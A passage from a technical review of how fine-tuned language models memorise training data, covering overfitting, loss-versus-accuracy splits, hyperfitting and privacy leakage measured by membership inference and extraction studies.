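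The models learned the first rule. Their accuracy on new applicants ranged from 30 to 100 per cent, and larger models were more accurate. Validation loss kept falling for a long time, and at its minimum the models had memorised almost nothing, because they could derive the portal numbers from the files.

None of the models learned the other four rules. Validation loss reached its minimum early, and by then the models had memorised more than under the first rule. As training continued, they tied each number more closely to the applicant's name. They generally memorised more in this later phase when the rule was harder. With the fourth rule, the two larger models eventually reproduced the exact portal numbers of 15 to 20 per cent of the training applicants from memory. Their twins, which had never trained on those applicants, reproduced none.

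A run of 425 epochs on 200 applicants gave more extreme results. The target assigned the secret less than ten times the probability that the twin did with the easiest rule, but several thousand times the probability with the hardest. Memorisation of the email addresses and phone numbers in the same files stayed about the same whatever the rule. Because nothing else about the data had changed, this is good evidence that the rule's difficulty caused the difference.

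How hard a rule is to learn depends on the model. The second rule is simple once stated, yet even the largest of these models failed to learn it from 1,000 examples. A stronger model might learn it and so memorise less. That would fit the addition experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which an adapter on a model that could already add stored almost nothing about particular problems.

### Rare examples among easy ones

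Real datasets often mix answers that a model can work out with arbitrary facts that it can't. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues studied an extreme case by putting 20 examples with unguessable answers into a set of 2,000. Each asked for the applicant's favourite number, a random four-digit number that appeared nowhere in the file. When they trained on the 20 examples alone, validation loss was lowest after one epoch because there was nothing general to learn. In the mixture, the easy examples kept validation loss falling for about ten epochs, and the model trained on the 20 unguessable examples in every epoch. The favourite numbers ended up about 66 times as probable as after training on the 20 examples alone in the 70-million-parameter model, and 15 times as probable in the 160-million-parameter one. The results varied widely between repeated runs, so these figures are only orders of magnitude.

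The effect may be weaker in the models people usually fine-tune. In a similar mixture with 20 medical cases, it was large in a 160-million-parameter model but absent in Pythia-1B and Llama 3.1 8B. The two larger models learned the easy task in one or two epochs, so early stopping ended the run before they had trained on the rare cases many times.

### Dataset size, learning rate and model size

Smaller datasets led to more memorisation of each example in all three testbeds. After a fixed number of epochs, the secrets were about 5,500 times as probable as unseen values in a model trained on 20 applicants, but only 2.7 times as probable in one trained on 2,198. In the essays and APEX, small sets did not take more passes to reach the best-validation checkpoint, so extra passes don't explain the difference there. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that each example in a small set gets a larger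 share of the updates, and that a small set has less shared structure for the model to learn.

Results from Kopiczko and colleagues seem to conflict with this. After 16 epochs, their models predicted nearly every training token correctly, whether they were trained on 200 examples or 3,200. But a token counts as correct if it is the model's top choice, so this measure doesn't distinguish a probability of 0.6 from one of 0.99.

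A higher learning rate increased memorisation at the best-validation checkpoint in 14 of 15 series of runs. When Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compared runs at the same training loss, those with higher rates had still memorised more, so faster training doesn't fully explain the effect. The difference was large when measured by the probability of the secret but much smaller under TRA, because a higher rate also makes the twin more confident and TRA subtracts that part. They don't know why the rest of the difference remains.

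The number of epochs alone is a poor guide to memorisation. In one mixture, a run at a low learning rate memorised almost none of the rare examples in 129 epochs, while a run at the usual rate memorised them strongly in 24. But a low rate may only delay memorisation. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025), perplexity on test answers was still fairly low after ten epochs at a low learning rate, but after twenty it had risen to about the level reached at a rate ten times higher.

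Earlier work suggested that larger models memorise more. In 2022, Tirumala and colleagues trained models from scratch and found that larger ones needed fewer passes over the data to predict 90 per cent of their training tokens correctly, even at the same learning rate. Larger models also memorised more before overfitting, although this count includes tokens that any good model could guess.

Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, used a stricter test in fine-tuning. They gave each model 12 to 20 tokens of a training example and checked whether it reproduced the next 20 exactly. Pythia 2.8B did so for 12 per cent of examples, Pythia 12B for 22 per cent and Llama 3 70B for 26 per cent.

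At the best-validation checkpoint, however, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found no consistent effect of model size. Memorisation rose with size on MedCase but hardly changed on the portal numbers. On the essays, the 1-billion-parameter model memorised the most when all sizes had the same learning rate. It memorised less than the smallest model when it had a lower learning rate, as larger models often do in practice. Claims about model size are hard to interpret without knowing the learning rate and when training stopped.

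### Uneven memorisation

Averages can hide the examples a model has memorised most. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Memorization in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 9,723 medical questions and answers for 100 epochs. They gave the model the first 100 characters of each example and counted how many words it then got right in a row. Most examples scored low, but the longest match passed 10 words by epoch 10, when training loss was still above 1.0, and it eventually reached 16. Spot checks would probably have missed the worst case, since the longest match in a random sample of 455 examples was more likely to be 8 words than 16.

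Chance could produce some of this skew. If a model had an even chance of getting each next word right in every example, about one example in a thousand would have a run of ten correct words, or nine or ten examples in a dataset of this size. Li and colleagues found that the match lengths roughly followed the distribution this would produce.

*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* has better evidence that some examples are memorised more than others, because its scores average over many models. The score never rose above 0.2 for 85 per cent of news articles, but a tail of highly memorised articles grew longer with more epochs. Tirumala and colleagues found that models memorised nouns and numbers sooner than verbs and adjectives. This may be because names and numbers, which are also the words most likely to be private, help to identify a particular passage.

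The surrounding data can change which examples a model memorises. When Li and colleagues placed 200 of the medical examples in a general question-and-answer dataset, the model's memorisation of some of them changed greatly.

They also found that the longest matches grew faster in small sets. In the first 100 training steps, the longest match reached 70 words with 256 examples but stayed below 20 with 1,024. But repetition explains part of this difference, because with batches of 64 examples, 100 steps amount to 25 passes over the smaller set and about 6 over the larger one.

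### Early warning signs

A model often reproduces fragments of a training example before it can reproduce the whole passage. Slack and Al Moubayed fine-tuned models on up to 5,000 examples for up to eight epochs. After each epoch, they scored the model's output by how many sequences of four to six tokens it shared with the true continuation. Examples that the model would reproduce word for word an epoch later usually had much higher scores than examples it never memorised. The difference was largest for summaries and instruction following. Some difference is to be expected, since a model is likely to get a passage partly right before it gets it completely right. The comparison is also between groups, so it doesn't show how reliably the score would predict whether a single example will be memorised.

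The score can still help decide when to stop training. Memorisation rose steeply in the first few epochs, often before validation perplexity or task performance was at its best. Slack and Al Moubayed stopped training Pythia 12B once the average score passed 20 per cent. The model then reproduced 10 per cent of the examples instead of 22 per cent, but its task performance was about 8 per cent below the best.

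They also tried freezing all but the top layers of Llama 3 8B. With more layers unfrozen, partial memorisation was lower in the first few epochs but higher later. They suggest that extra trainable layers delay overfitting but eventually make it worse. If so, freezing layers would help most in long runs and could be counterproductive in short ones.

In classification tasks, training loss can signal memorisation even earlier. *Predicting memorization within Large Language Models fine-tuned for classification* (2024) uses a checkpoint saved when the median training loss has fallen by about 95 per cent to predict which examples the model will have memorised by the end of training. For Mistral on a set of science questions, that point came a fifth of the way through the first epoch. Tänzer and colleagues could identify most of the mislabelled examples using only each example's training loss. If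 an example still has a high loss after the model has learned the general pattern, the model can fit it only by memorising it.

### Loss curves that drop at each epoch

Memorisation can also be visible in the training curve. Howard and Whitaker (2023), in *Can LLMs learn from a single example?*, fine-tuned a model on multiple-choice science questions for three epochs. Training loss barely changed within the second and third epochs but dropped suddenly at the start of each, from 0.8 to 0.5 and then from 0.5 to below 0.2. They suspected a bug until other developers reported the same pattern with different training code, and with both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

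The steps make sense because training software records each batch's loss before updating the model on it. The loss is therefore measured on new examples in the first epoch, on examples the model has trained on once in the second, and on examples it has trained on twice in the third. If the model retains what it learned from each example until it sees that example again, the loss drops as soon as the second epoch begins and then stays near the new level. The model only has to retain this for one epoch, which is short when the dataset is small. The size of the first drop is roughly the generalisation gap after one epoch.

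Howard and Whitaker tested this explanation by raising and then lowering the learning rate within each of two epochs, with the batches in the same order both times. In the second epoch, training loss fell sharply on batches that the model had first trained on at a high rate, and rose again on those it had first trained on at a low rate. Validation loss rose while training loss fell. If the high learning rate at that point had simply sped up general learning, validation loss should have fallen too.

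In later work, *The Epochal Sawtooth Phenomenon*, Liu and Ma (2024) found another possible cause of loss curves that drop at the start of each epoch and then climb gradually until the next. They attribute the pattern partly to Adam, the most common training algorithm, which bases each update on running averages of recent gradients. Reshuffling the data between epochs brings back some examples from the end of one epoch at the start of the next, while those averages still favour them. Without reshuffling, the sawtooth nearly vanished. Liu and Ma also reproduced it in a simple minimisation problem with no neural network, and conclude that it isn't necessarily a sign of overfitting.

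This can't be the whole explanation for Howard and Whitaker's results, because they didn't reshuffle in the experiment with the varying learning rate. But it does mean that a drop in training loss needs checking against held-out loss. In *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026), the training curve had steps at both epoch boundaries. Training loss fell from about 1.0 early in the run to 0.29, while validation loss fell from about 1.0 to 0.47, levelling off but not rising. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning through Model Growth* (2025) reports similar steps in runs where validation loss did rise. So the steps can appear whether or not the model is getting worse at predicting new text.

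Two other experiments suggest that one pass can be enough to memorise an example. *Democratizing AI* (2025) tested whether models could reproduce the last 50 tokens of articles they had trained on. A model with 70 billion parameters memorised entire documents after a single pass, while small models memorised very little. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues updated much smaller models on one example at a time instead of in batches of 16, so each example had a whole update to itself. On MedCase, one such pass led to as much memorisation as seventy epochs of ordinary training at the same learning rate. On the essays, however, several epochs of ordinary training led to more memorisation than the single pass.

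However, recognising an example after one pass is different from learning something general from it. When Tänzer and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on data in which only a few sentences contained a certain type of name, it learned to label those sentences but not new ones. It needed about 25 examples before it used the label on new text at all, and about 100 before its accuracy levelled off. Today's much larger models may need fewer, but a sudden drop in training loss is not evidence that they do.

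## When validation loss rises but performance improves

Several experiments have produced fine-tuned models that got better at solving problems or writing prose while their held-out loss got much worse. People usually stop training when validation loss rises because they assume that a model that predicts new text less well will also do its job less well. This is true by definition if the model's only job is to predict text, but people want most fine-tuned models to solve problems or write prose.

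### Many passes over a few reasoning examples

The largest effect comes from Kopiczko and colleagues, who compared training on more examples with repeating fewer examples, keeping the total amount of training fixed. They fine-tuned three base models on answers with long chains of reasoning, covering mathematics, coding, instruction following and general conversation. They updated the model after every example, so the number of updates was the number of examples times the number of epochs. For instance, 51,200 updates could be one pass over 51,200 examples, 128 passes over 400, or anything in between. They trained each combination from the base model with its own learning-rate schedule.

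They tested the models on AIME 2024 and 2025, two sets of 30 competition mathematics problems, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Olmo3-7B scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher, depending on the benchmark, after 128 epochs on 400 examples than after one epoch on 51,200. The table gives average scores across the benchmarks. Token accuracy is the percentage of tokens in a sample of training answers that match the model's top prediction.

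| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3-7B score | Olmo3-7B token accuracy | Qwen3-8B score | Qwen3-8B token accuracy | Qwen3-4B score | Qwen3-4B token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 75.7 | 15.0 | 76.6 | 8.4 | 76.6 |
| 2 | 25,600 | 22.6 | 78.8 | 18.9 | 79.4 | 16.2 | 81.5 |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 | 84.1 | 25.4 | 84.2 | 21.8 | 88.5 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 92.2 | 33.4 | 91.6 | 29.1 | 96.1 |
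| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 98.0 | 37.6 | 97.7 | 25.7 | 99.9 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 100.0 | 36.2 | 100.0 | 22.9 | 100.0 |
| 64 | 800 | 38.9 | 100.0 | 34.4 | 100.0 | 18.7 | 100.0 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 100.0 | 30.4 | 100.0 | 12.4 | 100.0 |

All three models improved with repetition until they predicted nearly every training token correctly, then levelled off or got worse. Qwen3-4B's score peaked at 29.1 after 8 epochs and fell to 12.4 by 128, still above the 8.4 it reached after one. Kopiczko and colleagues note that this smaller model memorised faster, but they also trained it at a higher learning rate than the other two. Repetition may not explain the whole decline, because with a fixed budget more epochs also mean fewer examples, and the 400 used at 128 epochs may leave out too much.

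Olmo3-7B overfit badly by the usual measures, since its validation loss rose substantially while its training loss approached zero. Kopiczko and colleagues measured how much general knowledge the model forgot using MMLU, a multiple-choice test spanning 57 subjects. They compared training for many epochs on 200 examples with training for one epoch on increasingly large datasets. At the same number of updates, both lowered the MMLU score, but repetition lowered it less.

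Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found the same advantage in Qwen3-14B trained for 640 updates. Eight epochs on 2,500 examples gave 61.7 per cent on AIME 2024, against 48.0 per cent for one epoch on 20,000.

These results do not show that 400 examples are better than a large dataset trained on properly. A single pass over 51,200 examples is a short run, with about a forty-fourth as many examples as the supervised training of Olmo 3 Think 7B. More data also helped when the model saw each example enough times. When Ren and colleagues ran eight epochs over all 20,000 examples, in batches eight times as large, the AIME score rose to 66.0 per cent. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B for 16 epochs on mathematics solutions written by a larger Qwen3 model, and its average score rose from 26.1 with 400 examples to 35.5 with 1,600.

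### Learning to finish an answer

Much of the gain came from the models finishing more of their attempts. They could write up to 30,000 tokens per problem, and an attempt that hadn't reached an answer by then scored nothing. Olmo3-7B finished 24 per cent of its attempts after one epoch and 89 per cent after 32 epochs.

Kopiczko and colleagues report how often the model finished its attempts at GPQA questions and how often the finished attempts were right. After one epoch, it finished 30.8 per cent of its attempts and got 43.0 per cent of those right, so its overall score was 13.3 per cent, about half of what guessing would give. After 16 epochs, it finished 98.6 per cent and got 40.6 per cent of those right, which raised the overall score to 40.0 per cent. If accuracy on finished attempts had stayed at 43.0 per cent, the score would have risen to 42.4 per cent, so the higher completion rate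 accounts for the entire gain on this benchmark.

This may slightly understate what the model learned. The questions it could finish after one epoch were probably the easier ones, so matching that accuracy on nearly all the questions would be an improvement. Finishing also takes more than learning a format. Ren and colleagues found that early in training their models wrote very long answers and kept returning to unproductive approaches. Later answers were shorter and more often right, and the correct ones included more checks of intermediate results.

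### Drawing out existing abilities

Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repetition mostly elicits abilities the base model already has, which is also how Ye and colleagues explain the success of LIMO. In an experiment that fits this view, Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B for 16 epochs on solutions that ended in a wrong answer, and it did about as well as when trained on solutions that ended in a right one. Training on wrong answers gave 40.0 per cent on AIME 2024 and 29.3 per cent on GPQA, against 37.3 and 23.4 per cent for right answers. If the model were learning its mathematics from the examples, the wrong ones should have led to lower scores. This is only weak evidence, however, because a solution with a wrong final answer can still consist mostly of sound steps, and the wrong solutions probably came from harder problems.

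A more direct test is to teach a model something it can't yet do. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, used multiplication of five-digit numbers in base 7, with a limit of 2,048 tokens per answer. The base model solved 0.2 per cent of these problems. After the same number of updates, a model trained repeatedly on a small set of solutions solved 37.9 per cent, while one trained once on a larger set solved 66.3 per cent. Repetition did worse here, as one would expect if a few examples are enough to show a model how to use an ability it has, but learning a new procedure takes variety. This is only one synthetic task, though, and the base model seems to have lacked an efficient method rather than the ability to multiply, since it could do most of a small sample of these problems when it had four times as many tokens.

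### Confidence that loss punishes and accuracy does not

Neither finishing nor elicitation explains why held-out loss rises. It probably rises because it is measured against only one reference answer. Suppose the reference solution to a held-out problem is two tokens long, "Thus 12", and "So 12" would be equally correct. The numbers below are invented.

| | Before overfitting | After overfitting |
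|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Thus" | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Probability of "So" | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Probability of "12" after either word | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Loss on "Thus" | 0.92 | 4.61 |
| Loss on "12" | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| Average loss per token | 0.71 | 2.33 |
| Chance of a correct answer | 60% | 95% |

The loss more than triples because the model now assigns almost all its probability to a different opening word, which does not affect the answer. Accuracy improves because the same training also increased the probability the model assigns to the correct number.

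Training on one reference answer pushes a model in this direction. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* explains this with the gradient of the loss. Before a model converts its scores into probabilities, each possible next token j has a score zⱼ, and the loss changes with that score at the rate

∂L/∂zⱼ = pⱼ − 1 if j is the token in the training answer, and pⱼ otherwise

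Each update therefore raises the score of the training token and lowers the scores of all the others, including good alternatives. Over many epochs, these alternatives become very improbable. Some of this confidence carries over to new problems, and Kopiczko and colleagues found that the model's predictions on held-out text became more confident with more epochs.

Such confidence is harmful when the model prefers the wrong option. Suppose instead that the first token determines the method, and that only the method beginning with "Thus" works. Before overfitting, ten attempts would have a 99 per cent chance of including that method at least once. Afterwards, the chance is 10 per cent. The most probable answer is wrong in both cases, but repeated attempts help the overfit model far less.

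### Hyperfitting

In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2025) overfit models on purpose. They trained each model for 20 epochs on 2,000 256-token passages of fiction, which brought the training loss close to zero. Validation loss never fell, so early stopping would have kept the base model. They then had the models continue texts using greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Pretrained models tend to get stuck in loops when decoded like this. Given the start of a story, the pretrained TinyLlama repeated "He had to tell her he was going to be a dad" until it reached the length limit.

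Annotators compared each continuation with the original text's continuation. The table shows the percentage of the longer continuations that they preferred to the original or found equally good, along with the models' perplexity on the opening 32 tokens.

| Model | Rated as good or better, base | Rated as good or better, hyperfitted | Perplexity, base | Perplexity, hyperfitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
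| TinyLlama 1.1B | 4.9 | 34.3 | 245 | 467 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 17.1 | 45.2 | 34 | 545 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.6 | 42.9 | 36 | 389 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34.4 | 52.4 | 29 | 255 |

Greedy decoding puts the base models at a disadvantage, and most applications add some randomness. With random sampling, the base Llama 3.1 8B reached 38.5 per cent, so hyperfitting improved on that score by only about 4 points. The improvement was larger for the two smaller models.

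Besides worsening perplexity, fine-tuning lowered MMLU scores by about 6 points for Llama 3.1 8B and about 1 point for DeepSeek. The models also occasionally reproduced their training data. The longest passage that DeepSeek's output shared with the fiction dataset grew from 9 tokens to 40, although fewer than 2 per cent of the texts shared more than 10 tokens in a row. Copying doesn't explain the better ratings, which hardly changed when Carlsson and colleagues blocked it. But the annotators were judging which text they preferred, so their ratings don't measure whether the text was true.

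Hyperfitted models are very confident. Llama 3.1 8B gave its top token an average probability of 74 per cent, up from 48 per cent. This higher confidence can't be why greedy decoding improved, because greedy decoding picks the top-ranked token whatever its probability. Carlsson and colleagues therefore suggest that training a model to a very low loss teaches it to rank acceptable tokens first, even where its probabilities are poor.

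Later work supports the idea that hyperfitting changes how the model ranks tokens. In *Beyond Temperature*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) lowered TinyLlama's temperature, which sharpens the probabilities but keeps their order, until its predictions were as confident as those of a hyperfitted copy. Its text stayed repetitive, with a ratio of distinct tokens to total tokens of 0.397, against 0.684 for the hyperfitted copy. This result was almost inevitable under greedy decoding, because changing the temperature doesn't change which token ranks first. The more informative finding is that the hyperfitted model's top choice differed from the base model's at about 40 per cent of positions, and that 13 per cent of the tokens it chose had ranked below tenth in the base model.

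They also tried adding a fixed bonus to the 500 tokens that had risen most in rank. This made the text more repetitive, so the new ranking seems to depend on context. Activations changed most in the final layer, and training adapters on the last five layers alone gave part of the benefit. It cut repeated pairs of tokens from 59 to 35 per cent, compared with 14 per cent when they trained the whole model. These results show where the change occurs, but not why overfitting on a few thousand passages should improve the ranking. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, however, training adapters reduced repeated pairs, but training all the weights barely did.

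### Over-memorisation

*Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* describes a similar split between loss and accuracy in mathematics. After 20 epochs of fine-tuning on worked problems, Llama 3.1 8B had a perplexity of 16 on the reference solutions to GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, which means it typically gave the next token of the reference solution a probability of about 6 per cent. It still answered more than 70 per cent of the problems correctly. The researchers call this over-memorisation. They report the same pattern on GPQA, but accuracy levelled off at about 25 per cent, which is what guessing would achieve.

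To find out what had deteriorated, the researchers compared two checkpoints from one run, saved after 3 and 10 epochs. Accuracy on GSM8K barely changed, from 75.6 to 76.4 per cent. On six benchmarks further from the training data, the average fell from 60.2 to 58.1 per cent, although one of the six improved. When the researchers added a harmless opening such as "First, let's tackle this step by step together", the later checkpoint scored 1.7 points lower on average than the earlier one. It was also more overconfident, and its answers to the same question were less varied. Given three or more attempts at a problem, it was less likely than the earlier checkpoint to get at least one right.

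These losses are small, and the evidence for them comes mostly from comparing two checkpoints. Averaging the weights of the two gave better results than either, with 78.5 per cent on GSM8K and 61.4 per cent on the more distant benchmarks. So the later epochs apparently taught the model something useful as well as making it more rigid.

### Damage that appears only in later training

Repeating training examples can make a model's reasoning easier to disrupt when developers fine-tune it again, as they often do. Sheikh fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B-Base on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems. One copy trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and another on 4,480 solutions once each, with the same number of updates. Both solved about 95 per cent of held-out problems, as the base model already did. After one epoch of ordinary instruction tuning on unrelated requests, the copy trained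 on 4,480 solutions was unaffected, but the copy trained on repeated solutions fell to 86.0 per cent. Twenty updates at three times the learning rate reduced its accuracy to 59.3 per cent.

A third copy trained on the same 579 problems just as often, but with a new solution each time, and was not damaged. The damage therefore comes from repeating the same text, not from having few problems. Overconfidence doesn't fully explain it either. Sheikh made another copy more confident without repeating any text, and it withstood the later training, although its predictions had moved only three-quarters as far from the base model's.

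The ability was still there, since five updates on new reasoning examples restored almost all of it after the harsher test. The size of the drop varied widely between runs, and all the experiments used LoRA, so results may differ for full fine-tuning. But the problem did not show up in the usual test, a benchmark score at the end of fine-tuning.

### Overfitting by loss and overfitting by task

These cases require distinguishing two kinds of overfitting. A model is overfit by loss if it has a large generalization gap, and overfit by task if further training has made it worse at new problems of the kind people want it to solve. After 128 epochs, Olmo3-7B was overfit by loss but not by task, while Qwen3-4B was overfit in both senses.

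Validation loss can also rise without performance falling on tasks other than mathematics and storytelling. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained models for the AI infrastructure company Baseten on 5,000 examples from each of four customers' tasks. Validation loss was lowest at about two epochs. By eight epochs, it had risen by 40 to 120 per cent on the harder tasks. Scores from an automated judge held steady or rose. The judge is a lenient test because the company had revised the training examples until they passed it.

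O'Neill and colleagues also found that 10,000 fresh examples gave a lower validation loss than two passes over 5,000. This need not contradict Kopiczko and colleagues' finding that repetition improved benchmark scores, because their heavily repeated runs also had a higher validation loss.

Overfitting by task is the kind that matters for capability, and it always depends on which task one tests. In one of the Baseten runs, the score on a general instruction-following test fell from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight, even though performance on the customer's own task didn't suffer. Ren and colleagues found that long training on mathematical reasoning also improved coding and science, but made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Their models clearly overfit by task only under an aggressive schedule of 16 epochs at twice the usual learning rate with no decay, which lowered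 scores on most benchmarks, including mathematics.

Validation loss is a poor guide to this kind of overfitting. In one LoRA run in the over-memorisation study, validation perplexity was lowest at epoch 2, but validation accuracy was highest at epoch 9. The epoch 9 checkpoint scored 1.3 points higher on problems similar to those in training but 2.7 points lower on less similar ones. The researchers recommend choosing the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy among those whose perplexity stays within a set limit.

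Privacy depends on overfitting as measured by loss, which benchmark scores don't capture. A training example can be identified when the model predicts it better than similar text it has never trained on. The simplest form of membership inference therefore classifies an example as training data if its loss is low. Between epochs 3 and 10 of the over-memorisation run, the chance that this method would rank a random training example above a random unseen one rose from 58.5 to 72.2 per cent, while accuracy on GSM8K improved slightly. The conflict between privacy and performance is sharper for Olmo3-7B, which did best on the reasoning benchmarks once it predicted practically every token of its training answers correctly. Given one of its training questions, such a model could reproduce long stretches of the answer by greedy decoding. That does little harm with public mathematics solutions but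 would matter a great deal with medical records.

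## Whether fine-tuning data leaks more than pretraining data

The claim that fine-tuning data leaks more than pretraining data can be practical or causal. The practical claim is that a typical fine-tuning example is easier to extract or identify than a typical pretraining example. The causal claim is that the fine-tuning stage itself increases leakage, so the same text would have leaked less in the pretraining data if it had been repeated as often and tested in the same way. If fine-tuning data leaks more only because developers repeat it more, then only the practical claim is true, and repeating the data less would protect it.

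### A law for membership inference

Morris and colleagues provide the best argument for the practical version. They trained models from scratch on text datasets of different sizes and tested how well loss identifies the training examples. They scored this test by F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that are training data with the share of training data that the test flags. In their setup, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

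The score depends on the size of the dataset relative to the model's capacity. It is close to 1 for small datasets and falls towards 0.5 along an S-shaped curve as the dataset grows. To test this law, Morris and colleagues used it to choose datasets that should give scores of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55, the largest nine times the size of the smallest. A model with 1.56 billion parameters scored 0.96, 0.71 and 0.55, and one with 124 million scored 0.98, 0.66 and 0.53. The law was accurate at both ends of the curve but up to nine points too high in the steep middle.

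Under this law, the test fails on the average example once a model has trained on about 100 tokens per parameter. The 8B model discussed earlier trained on about 1,900 per parameter. But the test should almost always succeed on a set of a thousand examples that takes up 1/22,000 of the model's capacity.

But the law doesn't include the length of training. After one pass over a thousand examples, a model may have hardly any generalization gap, which leaves little signal for a test based on loss. For small-data fine-tuning, the law is better read as a prediction of what happens if training continues.

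Average results can also hide leakage in individual cases. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues cite a 2026 audit of medical imaging models in which the membership inference test barely beat chance overall but identified some patients almost perfectly. Identifying an example as training data is also easier than extracting it. In some of the models that Morris and colleagues trained, membership inference scored 0.97, although they couldn't extract any of the training passages.

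In the extraction experiments, models trained on a very large dataset without duplicates completed some training passages word for word, but they completed unseen passages about as often. Those completions were good guesses, so a count of extracted text, in this study or in others, means little without a count for text the model never trained on.

### What a fair comparison would hold equal

The two stages differ in at least five ways that affect leakage.

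| | Typical pretraining | Typical small-data fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Mostly one pass, with some duplicates | Several passes |
| Recency | Up to trillions of tokens before the end of training | The last data the model trains on |
| Size of updates | Each example shares an update with a very large batch | Each example shares an update with perhaps 8 to 64 others |
| Type of text | Web pages, papers and code | Often records or answers in a fixed format |
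| What the tester knows | Often only that a text might be in the corpus | Often the exact words that come before the private detail |

The first three make fine-tuning data easier to memorise. The learning rate belongs with the size of updates, since higher rates increase memorisation even at the same training loss. The type of text matters because a model can guess common phrases but not account numbers. It can also distort the result of a membership test. For instance, if the unseen texts are newer than the training texts, the test may succeed by detecting dates.

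A direct test of the causal version would put the same invented records into one model's pretraining and fine-tuning data, equally often, then look for them with the same prompts. None of the experiments below does this. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues write that fine-tuned models leak personal information at higher rates than pretrained ones, but they support this by citing separate studies of each. The fine-tuning experiments can show which of the five differences matter.

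### Varying repetition alone

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) varied repetition directly in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters on 75,000 ordinary examples plus 800 email addresses and phone numbers. Each address or number came with its preceding text and appeared 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times in the data. They trained LoRA adapters for three epochs, so a value that appeared 10 times in the data was used 30 times in a full run. Afterwards, they gave each model the preceding text and checked whether its most probable continuation contained the value.

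Extraction rose steeply with repetition, but the number of repetitions needed varied by model. Gemma-2-2B reproduced 47 per cent of the values listed 5 times and 88 per cent of those listed 10 times. LLaMA-3.2-1B rose from 16 to 64 per cent over the same range and reached 95 per cent at 20 repetitions. Gemma-3-1B reproduced almost nothing up to 10 repetitions and only 8 per cent at 20, but 62 per cent at 50.

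Each repetition level used different values, so some values could have been easier to learn. Noor and colleagues checked this by training Gemma-2-2B on the same 50 values at five levels. The model reproduced none of them at 1 repetition, 36 per cent at 5, 90 per cent at 10 and 98 per cent at 50. This is strong evidence that repetition causes extraction. It also suggests that being in the fine-tuning data isn't enough, since the model didn't reproduce values listed once, even though they were among the most recent text it had trained on.

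Models also regenerate duplicated pretraining sequences much more often than unique ones, according to a 2022 study led by Nikhil Kandpal and cited by Noor and colleagues. If repetition explains most of the leakage in both pretraining and fine-tuning, a licence that appears thousands of times in a web corpus may leak more than a customer's address that appears once in a fine-tuning set.

The fourth model, VaultGemma-1B, provides some evidence on whether private pretraining can reduce leakage of fine-tuning data. Its developers pretrained it with differential privacy, a method that limits the influence of any single training sequence. It was the slowest of the four to leak, with 6 per cent of values extracted at 20 repetitions, but this rose to 46 per cent at 50. It also performed worst of the four on one of the ordinary tasks, so its slower leakage may reflect generally slower learning.

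The setup makes extraction fairly easy because the tester knows the exact preceding words and the fine-tuning data includes a task that requires the model to output personal details. Noor and colleagues didn't test full fine-tuning or models larger than 2 billion parameters.

### Names in hospital letters

In many real datasets, the private details are incidental to the task. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write follow-up plans from discharge letters, which contain names that the plans don't need. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, studied whether models memorise such details, using 26,306 German discharge letters, 2,553 German pathology reports and about 30,000 synthetic financial documents. They trained adapters for 10 to 25 epochs with early stopping. To test for leakage, they gave the model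 the 50 tokens before a name and, in a stronger version of the test, also the name's first letter.

They also ran the test on the base model, which almost certainly never trained on the letters because the hospital kept them on its own systems. Any name it produces is therefore a guess. The table shows results for Llama 3.2 1B on the discharge letters in the stronger test. The figures for the fine-tuned models are means over three to five runs.

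| | Names reproduced | Different names | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 25 | 15 | 0.52 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 45.6 | 14.0 | 0.72 |
| Fine-tuning with differential privacy | 27.3 | 13.0 | 0.70 |
| Fine-tuning, then unlearning | 29.0 | 13.8 | 0.70 |
| Fine-tuning, then preference tuning | 31.0 | 13.0 | 0.72 |

Fine-tuning raised the number of names reproduced but not the number of different names. One of the five runs accounts for much of the rise, with 91 names compared with 29 to 36 in the other four. Without the first letter, both the base model and the fine-tuned ones reproduced about one name. Szep and colleagues also counted how often a model produced any name from the dataset, correct or not. This count averaged 9,835 after fine-tuning, compared with 9,638 for the base model. Some other prompts raised the fine-tuned model's count from about 1,600 to 46,000. The same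 prompts raised the base model's count just as much, so they probably elicit common German names in general, although Szep and colleagues take the increase as a sign that the simple test underestimates memorisation.

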